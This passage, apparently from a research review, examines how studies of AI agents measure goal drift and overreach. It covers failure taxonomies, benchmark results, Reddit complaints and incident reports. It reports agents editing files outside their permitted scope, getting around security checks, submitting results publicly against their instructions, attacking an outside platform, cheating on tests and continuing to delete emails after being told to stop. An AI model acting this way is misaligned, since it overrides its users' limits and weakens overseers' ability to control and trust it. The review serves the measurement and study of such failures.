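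Screening for derailment alone would also be too narrow. It could miss runs like Qwen3-235B's, where the agent states the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks. Failure to sell was the most persistent form of drift in both trading studies. Adding the disobedience label to the screen would catch more of these runs, but it would also flag many more ordinary mistakes.

LumiMAS trains detectors to reproduce the logs of normal runs, then flags new runs that they reproduce badly. One detector uses the agents' text, another uses features such as running time and the number of tool calls, and a third combines the two. A language model then classifies each flagged run and can dismiss it as benign. The normal runs give the detectors a baseline of sorts, which MAST's labels lack, but a run can be unusual without the agents drifting from their goal.

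A researcher could restart a flagged trading run from just before the first wrong purchase and vary one thing at a time. If the agent buys correctly without the emails, the emails contributed to the failure. If it corrects itself when reminded of its goal, an oversight or a lost instruction becomes a more likely cause. If it acknowledges the reminder and still buys the wrong stocks, the evidence for a changed goal is much stronger, though the researcher would first have to rule out a misunderstanding about what the agent may sell.

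### Drift runs sorted by type of failure

No published study seems to have coded goal-drift runs with MAST or a similar failure taxonomy. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing constraint that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for breaking the constraint. A program checked for violations by searching for specific text, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted each step into "conscious drift", "capability failure", "ambiguous" or "complied".

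Sorting the violations changed how the researchers interpreted them. When the agent was told to skip a security check for speed and the comments argued for the check, GPT-5 mini violated the constraint more and more often, reaching 100% of runs by the ninth task. The judge found the same trend in openly planned violations. In another test, which required the agent to write test passwords into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to do so even without comments against it, but the judge did not find matching signs of intent. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these may be capability failures.

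That explanation is hard to accept, because the instructions contained the exact block of code to copy for each task. An agent that left out the passwords because it considered them unsafe, and said nothing about it, would look the same to a judge given only the constraint, the original file and the changes. Saebo and colleagues consider the text search more reliable, because the judge recognised intentional drift inconsistently.

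Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, divides drift differently, into abandoning a plan and carrying it out on the wrong object. The system stores its plan outside the language model. When Arjmandi removed this store in one game, the rate of abandonment rose from 0 to 1. But the agent was then compared with a plan it had never seen, so the result is closer to a check that the store works than to evidence that the agent gave up a goal. The score was also defined in only two of the three runs without the store, and the agents never completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs.

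## Off-task actions in successful runs and deployed agents

Goal-drift experiments score every run, but most failure taxonomies start from failed runs. Cemri and colleagues define failure as not achieving the task's objectives, and AgentRx, Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs. *Failure as a Process* includes 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones, but it locates the decisive error only in the failed runs and uses the successful ones to study recovery.

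Collecting only failed runs leaves out agents that finish the task but exceed their authority. Suppose the final check in the billing case tests only the invoices. An agent that fixes the rounding bug but also edits the shared library against its instructions would pass, so its trajectory would not be collected.

The gap widens as agents improve. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 100 of 1,000 runs, and this overreach doesn't affect whether a run passes. If half of all runs fail, about 50 of those cases are in failed runs; if a tenth fail, about ten are. A developer who looked only at failed runs would think overreach had fallen by 80%, when the agent was just passing more often.

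Some studies do include successful runs. Cemri and colleagues' judge labelled some successful ChatDev and MetaGPT runs, and Jha and colleagues compared successes with failures. An annotator can therefore apply MAST to a successful run, but few researchers have done so.

### Passing runs with a poor process

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) graded passing runs on how the agent reached its solution. They collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands coding agent with eight models on SWE-bench Verified, and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. Their software labels each step as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. It then merges several passing runs of the same task into a map of routes that worked, and scores other runs on how closely they follow the map and how orderly their progress is.

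Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below the cutoff for what Sahoo and colleagues call a "Lucky Pass". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The software also sorted these runs into five types:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Brute force: repeated, poorly planned attempts until one works | 42 |
| Incomplete implementation: a partial fix that the tests don't catch | 41 |
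| Minimal and unverified: a short run with no testing | 19 |
| Divergent but valid: an unusual approach that works | 15 |
| Excessive exploration: a very long, unfocused run | 5 |

Brute force, the type closest to blind trial and error, accounts for less than 4% of passing runs. The divergent runs arguably don't belong in the total. The 10.7% also depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues took the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot and applied it to a differently weighted score. Their human and model annotators agreed very well on whether a step was exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping (Fleiss' kappa = 0.933), but this doesn't measure agreement on whether a run was lucky.

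None of the five types covers an agent that exceeds its scope, and the method could hide such behavior. The software doesn't count a step as waste if it already appears in the map of successful routes, so if several passing runs had edited the shared library, that edit would look like part of a good solution.

Other studies come closer to measuring whether agents exceed their authority. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service runs on τ-bench. GPT-5 judged each successful run on six points, including whether the agent's actions followed company policy, whether it described the policy accurately, and whether it had done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed on at least one point, depending on the model and the type of customer service.

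Only the check on actions directly concerns whether an agent stayed within its authority. For the airline tasks, the published percentages work out to 13 action violations in about 120 successes by GPT-5, 14 in 96 by Kimi-K2-Thinking and 23 in 80 by Mistral-Large-3, so at most about 11%, 15% and 29% of their successes included a forbidden action. Most of these violations probably didn't change the airline's final records, because τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and an agent that changed an extra booking would normally fail. Coding benchmarks that only run tests don't check for extra changes in this way.

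The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't report a similar check on the successes that the judge passed, so it is unclear how many violations the judge missed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-Bench (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were of a single rule against sending text and a tool call in the same message, and a developer could reasonably ignore most of those. The three headline figures, from 10.7% to 83%, differ largely because the studies count different things, and none of them measures how often agents exceed their authority.

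### User complaints on Reddit

Users of deployed agents may object to an action even if the task succeeded. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used them to build a taxonomy called MANDATE. They define a failure as behaviour that departs from what the user expected of a delegated task, whatever the outcome. They exclude cases where the agent simply wasn't capable enough, which make up a large share of the failures other schemes record.

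They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the posts they collected. MANDATE sorts these into 23 types in seven groups. The largest group, at 29.0% of failures, concerns wasted resources and stopping at the wrong time. Misrepresentation makes up 17.3%, breaches of social norms 6.8%, exposure of information 2.5%, and gaming a measure of success 1.9%. The other two groups cover broken instructions and exceeded scope:

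| Group and type | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Adherence failure** | **1,778** | **26.8%** |
| Instruction violation: ignores an explicit requirement | 863 | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation: departs from the agreed or expected procedure | 763 | 11.5% |
| Planning failure: makes a plan that doesn't fit the task | 117 | 1.8% |
| Environment adaptation failure: keeps to a plan that events have overtaken | 35 | 0.5% |
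| **Autonomy boundary failure** | **1,037** | **15.7%** |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion: takes on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation: takes a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Security circumvention: bypasses or disables a safeguard | 88 | 1.3% |
| Over-escalation: asks when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Role boundary violation: acts outside its assigned role or mode | 52 | 0.8% |
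| Unsanctioned delegation: gives other agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

Over-escalation is the opposite of exceeding one's authority. Without it, the second group contains 956 failures, or 14.4% of the total.

Instruction violation and scope expansion overlap. For a later survey, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write short scenarios based on real posts, and one closely resembles the billing case. A user tells an agent to work only in the directory of a payments service, but it edits a configuration file in another project. The user repeats the limit, and a few minutes later the agent edits another unrelated file. The scenario illustrates scope expansion, but the agent also broke an explicit instruction. MANDATE gives the billing edit a more specific name than MAST does, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that forgot the limit from one that ignored it.

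### How the researchers coded the posts

One researcher read posts until she had found 15 failures in each of eight Reddit communities, and the team turned these 120 posts into a first codebook. GPT-5.1 then searched larger samples for failures the codebook didn't cover, which led to six more types. It then labelled the whole collection, quoting an excerpt for each failure, and the researchers kept only the labels the model gave a confidence of at least 0.7.

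Two of the researchers independently labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. Their average kappa was 0.71, and no label scored below 0.66. This makes it one of the few studies that give a lower bound for agreement on scope expansion. But the annotators were reading users' complaints, typically a couple of hundred words or less, in which the user had usually already said what went wrong.

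Against the labels the two researchers agreed on, the model had an average precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures. The true share missed could be higher, because most of the 95 posts were selected from those the model had already flagged, and only 25 were drawn at random. If 2.7% of posts describe a failure, those 25 would contain fewer than one on average, so the test provides little evidence about failures in posts the model didn't flag at all.

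### What the complaints leave out

The MANDATE percentages are shares of complaints. Nobody knows how many agent runs these Reddit users started, so the percentages don't show how often agents exceed their scope. Mittal and colleagues say they used Reddit to find types of failure, not to estimate their frequency.

People are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating than about a minor lapse. The communities also lean heavily towards coding, and r/ClaudeAI alone supplied 46% of the posts with failures. The share of adherence failures fell from 31.4% at the start of the period to 20.7% at the end. This drop is hard to interpret because agents may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest, or users may have started complaining more about other things.

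The survey indicates how much these biases matter. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about five failure types each, so 14 to 17 people rated each type. The ranking of types by how many people had experienced them had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by how often they appeared on Reddit. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. When the researchers first asked for an example of a failure, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it.

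Five of 17 respondents said they had experienced an agent bypassing a safeguard. They rated this among the most serious failures, and it was one of several serious types that respondents expected to be hard to notice. Users can't complain about actions they never notice, so Reddit posts can also miss off-task actions, even though they include successful runs. If the billing agent passes its tests and the developer doesn't read the changes, the edit to the shared library won't appear in a dataset of failed runs or on Reddit.

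### Two cases at OpenAI

Developers and outside investigators can see more than users can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI assigned it a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model found a significant improvement, got around the restrictions on outside access, and submitted its result publicly.

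The run was successful by the benchmark's standard, and other participants later used the method. Disobeying the task specification is the MAST code that fits best. Task derailment fits poorly because the model was reporting the result of its assigned work. MANDATE would record an instruction violation and a security circumvention. AgentRx labels only failed runs, so it would probably not have included this one.

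OpenAI attributes the behaviour to persistence and doesn't suggest that the model had developed its own goal. It adds that earlier models had found no way past the restrictions and gave up on the public submission. Those models were apparently attempting the same thing, so the new one differed more in persistence and skill than in aim. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the user's. The model may have lost track of the user's limit or given the benchmark's rules priority.

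Forgetting is a plausible explanation, because OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that forgotten instructions caused at least some of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't connect the finding to this case.

In another run, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security check stopped it, the model worked around the check and said in its comments and reasoning that this was the purpose, so a slip is very unlikely. The model exceeded its authority, but it was still seeking a solution to the assigned problem.

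In the second case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of the three came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack.

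In this case, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The inferred motive suggests that the agents were still pursuing the evaluation, but by an unauthorised route, presumably to get a better score. MANDATE's "scope expansion" and "security circumvention" therefore describe the behaviour more precisely than "task derailment", although an annotator could defend that label because attacking an outside company was not part of the exercise.

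The number of agents involved can't be treated as a rate either, because the agents read one another's messages, which makes 700 participants closer to one large event than to 700 independent decisions. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the logs should be interpreted with care.

### Incident collections

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers many more cases, in less detail. It lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of these involve both overreach and deception. METR scores overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope, so an agent that had lost the billing restriction during compaction would not qualify. Because METR selected for deliberate actions, its list can show that deliberate overreach occurs but not what share of off-task actions are deliberate.

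In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched users' posts for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports that they analysed over 180,000 transcripts from X and found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. New agent products came out in the same months, so part of the increase may be due to more people using agents and posting about them.

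*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on two public databases of AI incidents. These list cases that caused harm or controversy, so they would rarely include an unauthorised edit that did no damage.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) gives a secondhand account of a deployed agent whose behavior resembled that in the email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The agent began deleting a researcher's emails, although she had told it to wait for approval, and continued after she told it to stop. Huang writes that its memory system had dropped her original instruction. That would explain why the deletions started but not why they continued. Her commands to stop may not have reached the model, or it may have received them and kept deleting. Without the full log, we can't tell which happened.

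Lost instructions and obstacles don't explain every case, though. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards and had misconfigured some prompts, so these runs are poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

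METR's own tests provide one of the few figures with a known denominator. METR (2026) found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours, and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts the share at 16% of successes on the hardest tasks. Cheating on a test is only one way for an agent to exceed its authority, and hard tasks probably lead to more cheating than routine work does.

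Measuring a comparable rate for deployed agents would require checking runs whether or not they failed or drew a complaint. OpenAI may already have much of the data. When it restored access to its long-running model, it added a monitor that checks each run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint. Dividing the number of confirmed alerts by the number of runs would give a minimum rate, but OpenAI's report includes neither number.
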